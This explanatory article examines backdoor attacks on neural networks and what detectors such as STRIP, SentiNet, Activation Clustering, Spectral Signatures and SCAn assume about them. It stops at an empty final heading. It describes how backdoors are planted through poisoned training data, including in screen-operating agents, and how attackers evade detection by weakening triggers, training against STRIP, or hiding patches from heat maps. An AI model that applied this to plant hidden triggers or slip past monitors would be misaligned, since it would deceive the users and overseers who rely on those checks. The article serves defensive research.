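# What backdoor detectors assume: trigger dominance, class separability and attack design in STRIP, SentiNet, Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and distribution-based detectors

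## Backdoor attacks, and what it means for a trigger to dominate

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. The model performs well on ordinary data, so tests on that data don't reveal the backdoor. When an input contains the trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance, the model gives the output the attacker wants. The first demonstrations on deep neural networks appeared in 2017, and the detectors that later work still uses as baselines followed within about two years. Nearly all of that early research was on image classifiers, and most of the field's vocabulary comes from that work.

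A backdoor's trigger is secret and can have any shape, colour, size or position, so a defender cannot simply search for it and looks for a side effect of the attack instead. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) and *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) look for something in an input that overrides whatever else the image shows. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) and *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) look for two distinct groups among training images that share a label. SCAn, the detector in *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), compares the statistical shape of each class with that of the others. All of these detectors work when the attack leaves the expected side effect, so it matters which side effects an attack has to leave and which ones early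 attacks left only because nobody had a reason to avoid them.

### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example comes from *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three broad classes: stop signs, speed limits and warning signs. They copied some of the training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, labelled the copies as speed limits and added them to the training set. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. Small pictures of a bomb or a flower worked equally well as triggers. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

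In this attack, the yellow square is the trigger, stop signs are the source class (the true class of the triggered input) and speed-limit signs are the target class (the class the attacker wants the model to predict). The doctored training images, which here carry false labels, are the poison. In a clean-label attack, which is harder to build, the poison's labels look right to a human checker. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from the intended source classes that the model classifies as the target class, here 90.3%.

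A small amount of poisoned data can be enough to plant a backdoor. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, distinguish the share of poison in the whole training set from its share within a single class. Tran and colleagues used 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and the resulting backdoor worked on close to 90% of triggered test images. The poisoned images were 0.5% of the data but about 5% of the images under the target label, and the larger share is the relevant one for a detector that inspects one class at a time.

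In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks any pattern and has the network learn it. An adversarial example instead fools a network trained without tampering by exploiting a weakness in it, so the attacker has to compute a pattern that works.

A neural network transforms an image layer by layer into a vector of numbers, and a final layer turns that vector into class scores. Detectors look for poison in the image's representation, which is the vector of activations in a late layer, usually the last one before the output. Poison might show up there because many different vectors lead to the same label. Chen and colleagues built their detector on this fact. A network recognises an ordinary speed-limit sign by speed-limit features, but it assigns a poisoned stop sign to the same class because it finds stop-sign features together with the sticker. Gu and colleagues had already found three groups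 of neurons in a late layer of one of their traffic-sign networks that became active only when the trigger was present.

Offline detection inspects a training set or a finished model before anyone uses it, and online detection inspects inputs one at a time during use. In both cases, the true positive rate is the share of poisoned items the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. The false positive rate deserves more attention than it tends to get, because triggered inputs are rare. Suppose a car reads 100,000 signs, ten of which carry the sticker. A detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% will catch nine or ten of the stickered signs and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

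### Trigger dominance and how to measure it

Gu and colleagues poisoned only stop signs in their single-target attack and reported results only for those signs, so the results don't show whether the yellow square would also make the network classify a warning sign as a speed limit. A backdoor is source-agnostic if it works on inputs of any class, and source-specific if it works only on classes the attacker chose.

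Tang and colleagues introduced the idea of trigger dominance, meaning that the trigger determines the model's representation and prediction almost regardless of the rest of the input. They argued that the detectors of the time depended on triggers being dominant.

They measured this on GTSRB, a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes and 39,209 training images, using a small convolutional network. The trigger was a box pattern and the target was always class 0. For each source class, they took 200 images, pasted the trigger on, labelled them as class 0 and trained the network on the result. They varied the number of source classes from one to ten, and ran a control in which they increased the amount of poison but took it all from a single class. Each reported figure is the average of five runs.

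Besides the attack success rate, they recorded the global misclassification rate, which is the share of images from all classes that the model classifies as the target class with the trigger added. They also measured the trigger-only rate by pasting the trigger onto random images that belong to none of the 43 classes.

| Source classes | Poisoned images (share of data) | Attack success rate | Global misclassification rate | Trigger-only rate |
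|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 (0.5%) | 99.6% | 54.6% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 400 (1.0%) | 99.4% | 69.6% | 100% |
| 3 | 600 (1.5%) | 98.6% | 74.9% | 100% |
| 4 | 800 (2.0%) | 99.2% | 78.2% | 100% |
| 5 | 1,000 (2.5%) | 99.1% | 83.1% | 100% |
| 10 | 2,000 (4.9%) | 99.4% | 95.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 400 (1.0%) | 99.4% | 56.7% | 99.1% |
| 1 | 600 (1.5%) | 99.7% | 59.9% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 1,000 (2.5%) | 99.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
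| 1 | 2,000 (4.9%) | 99.6% | 67.1% | 100% |

The attack success rate is nearly the same for all ten attacks in the table, but the global rate ranges from 54.6% to 95.8%. The global rate depends much more on the variety of the poisoned images than on their number. Poisoning 2,000 images from one class produces a less dominant trigger (67.1%) than poisoning 400 images from two classes (69.6%). This makes sense because when every poisoned image shows the same kind of sign, "trigger plus this sign" and "trigger" fit the training data equally well. When the poisoned images show ten kinds of sign, the simplest rule that still fits is the trigger alone.

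Tang and colleagues emphasise the top row. The attacker poisoned only one class out of 43, but more than half of all triggered images were classified as the target, which suggests that the network learned the trigger separately from the sign. The trigger-only result also supports this. The trigger produces the target label 98.7% of the time on content that resembles no traffic sign, but only 54.6% of the time on real signs, and that average includes the source class, where it almost always succeeds. So the trigger is enough when nothing competes with it, and much less reliable when the image contains good evidence for another class. Detection depends on how often the trigger overrides such evidence, so the global rate, which is measured on real signs, is the better measure of dominance, and dominance is a matter of degree.

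Tang and colleagues offer one data point on how dominant a trigger must be for a detector to catch it. They ran Neural Cleanse on five backdoored models with different global misclassification rates. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that sends every image to that label, and it raises an alarm if one label's pattern is suspiciously small. As the misclassification rate rose, the pattern for the target label shrank, and at a rate of 50% it was small enough to count as an outlier. Five models is a small sample, but if the figure is roughly right, even the weakest attack in the table is just above the rate at which Neural Cleanse would detect it.

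The representations show a similar pattern. Tang and colleagues plotted the representations of triggered images from two source classes in two dimensions. In a clean model, the two groups were well separated from each other and from the target class. In the backdoored model, they overlapped, as if the network had partly lost the distinction between the two signs, but they stayed apart from genuine members of the target class. Here the trigger dominates, and the poisoned images are also easy to tell from clean data. The plot shows both properties, which may be why people so readily conflate them.

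Many definitions assume dominance. Guo and colleagues compute the attack success rate over triggered images from every class except the target, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, compute it over the whole test distribution. By Guo and colleagues' measure, a backdoor that made a network classify every stop sign as a speed limit but didn't affect other signs would score about 2% on a dataset of 43 equally common classes, and would look like a failed attack. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) defines a network as backdoored if some patch makes it assign every input carrying that patch to one class, which excludes source-specific backdoors.

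*IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from classifiers to software agents that read a screenshot and an instruction and then click somewhere. On a clean step, the instruction decides where the agent clicks. On a triggered step, a region of the screen that the instruction never mentions decides instead. The test changes the instruction and measures how far the model's internal state moves, then blurs a region of the screen and measures again. When the trigger was a patch that made the agent click on the patch itself, changing the instruction moved the internal state much less than normal. When the trigger was a faint icon blended over the whole screen, changing the instruction kept its effect, and only the blurring exposed the attack.

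That result is useful for the stop sign too, because it separates two meanings of "the trigger is in control". A trigger can cause an error without overriding the rest of the image, but it is dominant only if it does override it. Suppose a backdoor works only on stop signs. The sticker causes the error, since removing it changes the label back to "stop". But it does not override other content, because placing it on a warning sign leaves that sign's label unchanged.

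### Three assumptions that usually travel together

A detector may rely on the trigger dominating the model's prediction. STRIP and SentiNet do so explicitly. In the STRIP paper, Gao and colleagues restrict their threat model to triggers that work on any input, along with some variants, and describe this strength of the attack as the weakness they exploit.

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures also need latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean samples with the same label form distinguishable groups in representation space. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) gives two explanations of why this is so common. The first is dominance. To push an image out of its true class, the network learns a trigger signal so strong that it outweighs everything else, and only poisoned images contain that signal. The second is that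 the network learns the backdoor as a separate shortcut with little connection to recognising signs, so it need not represent the two tasks alike. The explanations are compatible, but they differ on what happens when an attacker weakens the trigger. Separability would disappear if it came only from the trigger's strength, but it could survive if it came from the network learning two unrelated routes to one label.

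Detectors also rely on assumptions about what attackers do, which are unrelated to how networks learn. These assumptions often come from the attacks that the detectors' designers happened to test.

- **One target.** Gu and colleagues broke this one in the same paper that introduced the stop sign. Their "all-to-all" attack on handwritten digits made a triggered 3 read as a 4, a triggered 4 as a 5, and so on, with an average error of only 0.56%. The trigger alone no longer determines the output here, since the network has to recognise the digit as well.
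- **A fixed trigger.** Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks from 2020 onwards in which a generator network makes a different trigger for each image, so a pattern lifted from one image is of little use on another.
- **A small region.** SentiNet requires the trigger to occupy a small contiguous part of the image. A faint picture blended over the whole frame does not. (Gao and colleagues present indifference to trigger size as an advantage of STRIP.)
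- **Poison in the minority.** When Activation Clustering splits a class in two by fit or by size, it treats the smaller part as suspect. The guarantee behind Spectral Signatures also covers only poison that makes up less than half of a class.

A toy example shows that separability and dominance are different properties. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, and the output layer assigns each image to the class whose centre is nearest. Each class fills a disc of radius 1: stop signs around (0, 0), speed limit signs around (10, 0) and warning signs around (0, 10). The sticker adds 6 to the first coordinate of any image that carries it.

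A stop sign with the sticker lands near (6, 0), which is 4 units from the speed-limit centre and 6 from its own, so the network classifies it as a speed limit and the backdoor works. A warning sign with the sticker lands near (6, 10), which is 6 units from its own centre and almost 11 from the speed-limit centre, so it is still classified as a warning sign. The trigger does not dominate, because it moves stop signs across a boundary they were fairly close to and the rest of the image still affects the classification. If there were more classes, each 10 units out along its own axis, their signs would also keep their original classification with the sticker. With 43 equally common classes, the global misclassification rate would be under 5%.

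In the training images labelled "speed limit", the clean images lie around (10, 0) and the poisoned ones around (6, 0), so a vertical line at 8 separates them perfectly. Tran and colleagues prove that their method is guaranteed to work if the squared distance between the means of the clean and poisoned groups is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the variance of each group in any direction and ε is the poison's share of the class. If images fill their discs evenly, σ² is 1/4. With poison at 10% of the class, the squared distance must be at least 15, and in the example it is 16. The condition depends only on the distance between the means, the variance bound and the poison's share, not on what the sticker does to a warning sign.

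In the reverse case, the sticker moves an image of any class to a random point inside the speed-limit disc. The trigger then dominates completely, but no method could distinguish poisoned images from clean speed-limit images by position.

In real networks, poisoned images can be separable even when the trigger is not dominant. Qi and colleagues tested a source-specific attack from Tang and colleagues, which adds correctly labelled images with the trigger to the training set. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 96.5% of its intended inputs. SCAn and SPECTRE, a 2021 detector that also analyses representations, each found all 150 poisoned training images. Activation Clustering found about a third of them, so the groups were distinct, but not enough for every clustering method to separate them.

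### What each detector needs from the defender

A detector also assumes that the person running it has certain knowledge and resources. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, records for each paper what the defender must know about the model and the trigger, and what extra data or models the defence needs. It treats these requirements as part of the threat model. This seems right, because a method that needs the training data can't be used by someone who doesn't have it, however low its error rates.

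| Detector | When it runs | Access to the model | Training data | Clean set | Limit on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Online | Output probabilities only | Not needed | Small held-out set | None |
| SentiNet | Online | Outputs and gradients | Not needed | Clean test images | None |
| Activation Clustering | Offline | Last-hidden-layer activations | Needed, may contain poison | Optional, helps to set a threshold | Less than half of a class |
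| Spectral Signatures | Offline | Representations, plus retraining | Needed, may contain poison | Not needed | An upper bound on the number of poisoned examples |
| SCAn | Both | Representations | Needed offline | Needed, about 1% to 10% of the training set in most tests | Fewer than half of the classes targeted |

A clean set is a small collection of samples that the defender trusts to be free of poison. STRIP blends clean images with each incoming image, SentiNet pastes suspicious regions onto them, and SCAn uses them to estimate how much images of one class normally vary. SentiNet also needs gradients, which measure how strongly each part of an image affects the model's score for a class. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so a customer who uses a classifier through a web service can run STRIP but not SentiNet.

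The choice of detector depends largely on the defender's situation. Guo and colleagues distinguish attackers who control the whole training process from attackers who control only part of it. Someone who downloads a trained model from a stranger faces an attacker with full control and can act only when using the model. This defender usually cannot get the original training set, which Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures require. A company that trains its own model on images from many contributors faces an attacker with partial control and has all the data those two methods need.

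The company may have no data it can trust. Chen and colleagues presented Activation Clustering as the first method of its kind to need no verified data, and noted that some earlier defences assumed 10,000 to 60,000 trusted samples for a simple handwritten-digit task. Checking images by hand is slow and does not always work. One trigger in Tran and colleagues' experiments was a single grey pixel near the corner of a photograph of an aeroplane, which a person could easily mistake for a bit of cloud. A checker can still notice an aeroplane labelled as a bird, but there is no such clue in clean-label poison, whose labels are correct.

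Spectral Signatures doesn't need a clean set, but the defender has to estimate the largest number of poisoned images that any class might contain. The method then removes one and a half times that many images from every class, whether or not the class is poisoned, before retraining. If the estimate is too low, poison stays in the training set, and if it is too high, the method discards good data from classes that nobody attacked.

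## STRIP and SentiNet: testing whether something in the input overrides other images

STRIP and SentiNet can be run on a trained model with a small set of clean images and without the training data. Both rely on the trigger being dominant.

This assumption is likely to hold when an attacker wants a useful backdoor. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the trigger is a pair of black-rimmed glasses, and a face-recognition model gives anyone who wears them the access rights of a privileged user. The attacker has a reason to make this trigger very strong, because the glasses have to work from different angles and in different light, and anybody can use them if they work on every face. But a defender can test for that strength without knowing what the trigger is, by changing the rest of the image and checking whether the prediction changes. Chou and colleagues note that SentiNet therefore detects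 strong attacks more easily than weak ones.

An attacker can respond by weakening the trigger, but the backdoor then works less often or in fewer places. The case for both detectors depends on how much effectiveness the attacker loses, and the evidence on this is mixed.

### How STRIP scores an input

STRIP stands for "strong intentional perturbation". Gao and colleagues introduce it with handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They stamped a nine-pixel square in the corner of 600 training images, labelled all of them as 7 and trained a network on the result. The network classified 99.86% of digits with the square as 7. They then superimposed a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 on separate copies of a clean 8, and the network's predictions for the four blends varied. When they did the same with an 8 that carried the square, the network classified every blend as 7.

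The full procedure for one incoming image is as follows.

1. Make N copies of the image. Gao and colleagues used 100 in most tests.
2. Draw N images at random from the clean set and superimpose one on each copy. Their labels don't matter.
3. Run the network on each blended copy and record the probability it gives to every class.
4. Compute the entropy of each copy's probabilities, and average the N results.
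5. Flag the image if the average is at or below a threshold.

Entropy measures how widely the network spreads its probability over the classes. *SpeechGuard* (2026), which adapts STRIP to speech recognition, writes the score with separate indices for the copy and the class:

H = (1/N) Σₙ ( −Σᵢ yₙ,ᵢ log₂ yₙ,ᵢ )

Here yₙ,ᵢ is the probability the network gives class i for blended copy n. A copy contributes 0 if the network puts all its probability on one class. With ten classes, a copy contributes at most log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, which happens when the network gives all ten the same probability.

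The defender has no triggered images, so the threshold has to come from clean ones. Gao and colleagues compute the score for many clean images, fit a normal distribution, choose a tolerable false positive rate and set the threshold at the matching percentile. For one of their CIFAR-10 models, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. A 1% false positive rate puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27. Gao and colleagues give 0.28, probably because they used unrounded figures.

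These numbers are easier to read as probabilities. A network split 60:40 between two classes has an entropy of 0.97 bits, which is roughly how unsure this network was about a typical clean blend. A 95:5 split gives 0.29 bits, so STRIP flags an image if the network stays about 95% sure of its answers when other photographs are superimposed on it.

The normal fit has a weakness at the low end, where the threshold sits, because entropy can't be negative but a normal distribution has no lower limit. For the digit model with the square trigger, the clean scores had a mean of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074. Gao and colleagues found that a false positive rate of 0.05% would require a threshold below zero, which no input could reach. A defender who wants very few false alarms could instead read the percentile directly from the clean scores, but reliably finding the lowest 1 in 2,000 takes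 several thousand clean images.

### Confidence and agreement are different things

The STRIP score is calculated by taking the entropy of the prediction for each copy separately and then averaging, so it doesn't compare predictions across copies. Gao and colleagues, however, describe it as a measure of how random the predicted classes are across the copies, and the digit example is about agreement between copies, since all four blends were classified as 7.

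Suppose there are only two copies, and the network assigns 100% probability to "speed limit" for one and 100% to "warning" for the other. The predictions are different, but each has an entropy of zero, so the average is zero and STRIP flags the image. If the network instead gives both copies 60% for "speed limit" and 40% for "warning", the predicted class is the same, but the average entropy is 0.97, and with a threshold of 0.27 the image passes.

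A measure of agreement would average the probabilities over the copies and then take the entropy of that average. In the example with two certain but conflicting predictions, the result would be 1 bit. In general, the entropy of the average equals STRIP's score, which reflects only confidence, plus a term that grows as the copies' predictions disagree more.

STRIP can still work because uncertainty within each prediction and variation between predictions usually occur together. Two ordinary photographs superimposed don't clearly resemble any one class, so the network's prediction is uncertain, and the classes it is split between depend on the second photograph. A strong trigger removes both the uncertainty and the variation.

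STRIP can fail even when the trigger is no weaker, because a network that is never very confident gives every input a high entropy score. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) reports a test of STRIP on models trained with strong regularisation, which helps them perform well on under-represented groups in the data but also makes their outputs less confident. No threshold flagged the triggered images without also flagging clean ones, and the paper suggests the low confidence as a reason.

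*CUBA* (2025) describes a backdoor that sends triggered images to various wrong classes instead of a single target. The triggered images' STRIP scores overlapped with those of clean images or were higher. The paper attributes this to STRIP's assumption of a single target class. That can't be the whole explanation if the test used the original formula, because confident predictions would score close to zero even if every blend were assigned to a different class. In that case, the network's predictions for individual blends must also have been uncertain.

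Gao and colleagues tried to defeat their own detector by training the network to be unsure about blended images. They superimposed ten clean images on each poisoned training image, gave the blends random labels and added them to the training set. Clean and triggered images then received similar scores, and the attack still succeeded on 99.95% of triggered images. But the clean scores were now above 3.0, near the maximum of 3.32, whereas a comparable model trained without these blends had a clean mean of 1.11. A defender who checked the clean scores before setting a threshold would notice the difference. Gao and colleagues treat this as a successful defence, which seems too generous because they tested only one crude version of the attack. An attacker who knows what normal clean scores look like could try to reproduce them.

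### STRIP's original results

The table shows the false positive rate, which Gao and colleagues call the "false rejection rate", and the share of triggered inputs that the detector misses, which they call the "false acceptance rate". They tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each row.

| Dataset and trigger | Mean clean score (standard deviation) | Misses at 2% false positives | Misses at 1% | Misses at 0.5% |
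|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 0.196 (0.074) | 1.1% | 1.85% | not reported |
| MNIST, heart | 0.189 (0.071) | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 (0.30) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 (0.31) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 (0.19) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP missed less than 1% of triggered inputs on average. The paper reports that the miss rate was always below 1%, but it was 1.85% for the square trigger on MNIST.

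The zeros come from a very wide gap. With the small trigger on CIFAR-10, the lowest score of any clean image was 0.029 and the highest score of any triggered image was less than a hundred-millionth. A threshold of 0.01 would have made no errors of either kind. A defender can't know this without seeing triggered images, so the defender sets the threshold by percentile and accepts a 1% false positive rate that turns out to be unnecessary. The car in the earlier example would still raise its 1,000 or so false alarms, even though the two groups are perfectly separable. (Also, zero misses out of 2,000 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.15%.)

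Gao and colleagues then varied the attack on CIFAR-10:

- **Transparent triggers.** They made the small trigger between 50% and 90% transparent and set the false positive rate to 0.5%. STRIP missed nothing up to 80%, and 0.10% at 90%, where the trigger is almost invisible.
- **A trigger as large as the image.** They laid a Hello Kitty picture over the entire frame at 70% transparency. The highest triggered score was 0.0024 and the lowest clean score 0.0035, so there was again a threshold with no errors.
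- **Ten triggers.** When each trigger had its own target class, the worst result was 0.1% misses at 0.5% false positives. When all ten led to the same class, there were no errors. The number of triggers matters little here because STRIP tests one input at a time and only one trigger is in it.

The transparency test gives little support for the conclusion the STRIP paper draws from it, that an attacker who tries to evade STRIP will sacrifice attack success. At 90% transparency the attack success rate was 99.93%, compared with 100% for the more visible triggers. The attacker lost almost no attack success, though in this case the more transparent trigger was also almost no better at evading STRIP.

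The network's quality made some difference. On a shallow network with only 70% accuracy on clean images, STRIP missed 0.6% of triggered images at a 1% false positive rate. The trigger had stopped working on most of the images that STRIP missed, so a miss was often not a successful attack.

STRIP also requires little computation. On GTSRB, ten copies were enough to separate clean inputs from triggered ones, and the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction. To choose the number of copies, N, without any triggered images, Gao and colleagues suggest increasing it until the spread of the clean scores stabilizes.

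The method also works on other kinds of data if there is a suitable way to perturb the input. In *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) perturbed text by replacing some of the words, which usually leaves a one-word trigger in place, and used perturbations suited to audio for speech. At a 3% false positive rate, the detector missed on average 1.1% of triggered inputs for text and 3.55% for audio.

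### Later tests are less favourable

Other groups have found a sharper difference between kinds of trigger than Gao and colleagues did. *NCCR* (2025) compares detectors on larger networks with four attacks. On a scale where 1 is perfect, STRIP scored 0.988 on CIFAR-10 and 0.980 on GTSRB when the trigger was a patch, but 0.742 and 0.706 when it was a picture blended over the image. STRIP scored between 0.63 and 0.68 on two other triggers that spread over the whole image, a wave pattern and a fake reflection.

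One plausible reason is that STRIP superimposes a second photograph, which makes every feature of the original fainter. A high-contrast patch remains recognisable, but the second photograph can obscure a faint pattern spread over the whole frame. If this is the reason, the Hello Kitty result shows that a network can learn to recognise a faint trigger even after superimposition, and *NCCR* shows that networks often don't.

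*Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports a weaker result for STRIP, even on a model with an ordinary poisoning backdoor. STRIP caught 81.7% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 10% and did much worse with blended triggers, physical objects and photo filters.

Kou and colleagues adapted STRIP to their screen-operating agents. When an icon in the corner of the screen made the agent click on a fixed spot, STRIP caught 93.7% of triggered steps with a 1.1% false positive rate. On each of their four other attacks, it caught at most 16.9%. One of these used the same icon but made the agent type text chosen by the attacker, so a bold, fixed patch is apparently not enough for STRIP to detect an attack once the model's output is more complicated than a class label.

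Speech models raise a practical problem too. STRIP needs the probability of every class, and as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, point out, most commercial services return only the predicted label. Their own detector records whether the label changes when they disturb the recording, which makes it a test of agreement in the sense above. It also adds a test that doesn't need dominance. Mild distortions that leave speech intelligible tend not to change the label of a clean recording, but they often break a trigger. The combined detector reached an average AUROC of 97.92% over seven attacks. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.)

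Riaz and Yu (2026) test the assumption of trigger dominance most directly in *Low-ASR Backdoors*. They planted ordinary backdoors, then continued training on triggered images with correct labels until the attack success rate was low. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. STRIP scores for triggered images clustered near zero before this extra training and overlapped with the clean scores afterwards. When Riaz and Yu gradually increased the strength of the disturbance, the weakened triggers lost their effect at much lower strengths than the original ones.

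Some of that overlap is harmless. If a trigger usually fails, the network classifies most triggered images correctly, and STRIP has no attack to detect in them. But the attacker in Riaz and Yu's scenario keeps a copy of the model, tries many triggered images on it and submits one that works. The relevant measure is how often STRIP would miss an image chosen this way, which score distributions over all triggered images don't show. The experiment does show that evasion limits the attacker, who can still upload a carefully chosen picture to a web service but can't put a sticker on a stop sign and count on it working for every passing car. STRIP's assumption that the trigger dominates still looks reasonable against attackers who need the sticker to work.

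### How SentiNet works

SentiNet finds a suspicious region of an image, cuts it out and pastes it onto other images, whereas STRIP does not locate the trigger. Chou and colleagues designed SentiNet to detect any small object that changes a network's prediction on many different images, so it also covers adversarial patches, which work on networks that nobody has tampered with.

**Listing other classes.** A triggered photograph usually still shows its real subject. To find out what that subject might be, SentiNet divides the image into segments with selective search, a standard algorithm. It then runs the network on each segment and keeps the most confident predictions that differ from the prediction for the whole image. Chou and colleagues kept two of these predictions.

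**Finding the region.** SentiNet then uses Grad-CAM to produce a heat map of the parts of an image that most support a given class. Grad-CAM works on feature maps, which are grids of activations that show where in the image a layer detected some pattern. For each feature map Aᵏ in the last pooling layer, it averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in the map to get a weight αₖ. The heat map is max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ), so it is large where patterns that raise the class score are present. SentiNet forms a mask from every point above 15% of the maximum.

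The mask for the predicted class may cover more than the trigger. In one example, it also included the person's face. SentiNet therefore makes a mask for each of the other listed classes and subtracts it from the predicted class's mask. If the face supports another class and the trigger doesn't, only the trigger is left. SentiNet keeps both the full mask and the reduced ones as candidates.

SentiNet overlays each candidate region on a set of clean images (100 in the experiments) and counts how many the model then classifies the same way as the suspicious input. A small ordinary object rarely changes the classification of a whole photograph, but a dominant trigger usually does.

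**Repeating the test with noise.** A large region can change predictions just by covering what was underneath. To control for this, SentiNet fills the same region with random noise, pastes it onto the same clean images and records the network's average confidence. If confidence stays high, the region is too small to hide much, so any change in predictions caused by the original region must come from its contents.

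Each region gets two scores. Suppose pasting a region the size of a Post-it note onto 100 clean images changes the network's prediction to "speed limit" for 95 of them, and the network's average confidence is 90% when noise fills the same area instead. Both scores are high, which indicates an attack. A stop sign that fills most of the frame may change the prediction to "stop" for 80 of the 100 images, but noise of that size lowers the average confidence to perhaps 40%, so the sign probably changed the predictions by covering the original objects.

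The defender has no examples of attacks here either, so Chou and colleagues draw the boundary using clean images. They plot the two scores for each image, divide one axis into intervals and fit a curve through the highest point in each interval. A few clean points still lie outside the curve, and their average distance from it serves as a margin. SentiNet flags an input as an attack if it lies outside the curve by more than this margin.

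### SentiNet's original results

The true positive rates below count only attacks that actually changed the network's prediction.

| Network and task | Attack | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned face recogniser | Square trigger, random noise as control | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Trojaned face recogniser | Square trigger, checkerboard as control | 99.2% | 0.5% |
| Poisoned road-sign detector | Yellow flower on stop signs | 85.0% | 13.1% |
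| Untampered ImageNet classifier | Adversarial patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Untampered ImageNet classifier | Two adversarial patches | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| Untampered ImageNet classifier | Printed patch, filmed | 93.7% | 9.8% |

A trojaned network is one whose weights an attacker modified after training so that chosen neurons respond to a specially designed trigger.

Chou and colleagues report that, on average, SentiNet caught 96.22% of attacks and let through 95.36% of clean inputs. These figures are the means of the first five rows, which exclude the filmed patch, and they are a poor guide to how well SentiNet detects backdoors. Two of the five rows are for the same attack with different control patterns, and two more are for a network without a backdoor. The only row with a backdoor planted by data poisoning, the kind Gu and colleagues introduced, has by far the worst result of the five.

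That row comes from one of Gu and colleagues' own road-sign networks. Chou and colleagues put a yellow flower on 145 pictures of stop signs. The flower fooled the network on 134 of them, and SentiNet detected 114 of those. SentiNet also flagged 19 of the 145 clean pictures. At these rates, the car that reads 100,000 signs would raise about 13,100 false alarms while catching eight or nine of the ten stickers. Every clean picture in this test was a stop sign, so the false-alarm rate for other signs could be different.

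Chou and colleagues blame the heat maps. The layer that Grad-CAM uses has a 12 × 12 grid in this network, compared with 16 × 16 in the face recogniser. On a coarser grid, the mask includes more of the sign around the flower, so pasting the masked region onto other images gives less clear results. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the grid. If it is right, SentiNet's accuracy depends on a design detail unrelated to how dominant the trigger is.

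SentiNet's physical test used video of a banana with and without a printed patch next to it. The patch fooled the unprotected network in all 541 frames that showed it. SentiNet flagged 93.7% of these frames, along with 9.8% of the 610 clean ones. Despite these errors, a majority vote over every ten frames gave the right answer throughout both recordings.

### Can an attacker hide the region?

SentiNet fails if the heat map doesn't show the trigger, because it then cuts out the wrong region. Chou and colleagues argue that hiding a trigger from the heat map makes it less effective. Grad-CAM measures how strongly a region influences the prediction, and a region with little influence shouldn't be able to override other images.

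They tested this with an attacker who knows exactly how SentiNet works. The attacker could produce almost any heat map by adding noise to the entire image, but SentiNet's threat model allows changes only within a small area. Noise confined to such an area changed the heat map only nearby, so the attacker couldn't use it to make the heat map highlight a different part of the image.

The attacker could also design a patch both to fool the classifier and to keep the heat map away from the patch. Chou and colleagues varied the relative weight of these two goals, made 40 patches for each weighting and tested each patch on 100 images. As they put more weight on avoiding the heat map, the patches fooled the classifier less often. At the best compromise, both goals succeeded in about 10% of cases.

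Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, got much better results for the attacker. Their patches covered about 8% of the image. An ordinary adversarial patch contained 76% of the heat map's intensity and produced the intended class 99.98% of the time. A patch also optimised to stay hidden contained 7% and still succeeded 78% of the time. On two other network designs, the hidden patches succeeded more than 90% of the time. For 20 target classes, they also made reusable patches, the kind SentiNet looks for. All 20 were nearly invisible in the heat map, and 19 produced the target class on more than 84% of new images.

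So hiding does have a drawback, but it can be far smaller than Chou and colleagues' experiment suggests. Subramanya and colleagues' result undermines the claim that any influential region must appear in the heat map. It doesn't prove that these patches would evade SentiNet, because Subramanya and colleagues didn't run the rest of the method, and a faint trace of the patch might survive in one of the masks.

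Both experiments also leave out an advantage that backdoor attackers have, because they used adversarial patches on networks that the attacker couldn't change. A backdoor attacker often controls the training and could teach the network both to respond to the trigger and to produce misleading heat maps. Subramanya and colleagues cite work in which an adversary altered a network's weights for this purpose. Chou and colleagues do consider one attack of this type, in which the attacker trains the network to react to the noise pattern used as a control. They answer that the defender can choose the pattern after receiving the model.

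### Why only SentiNet needs a small trigger

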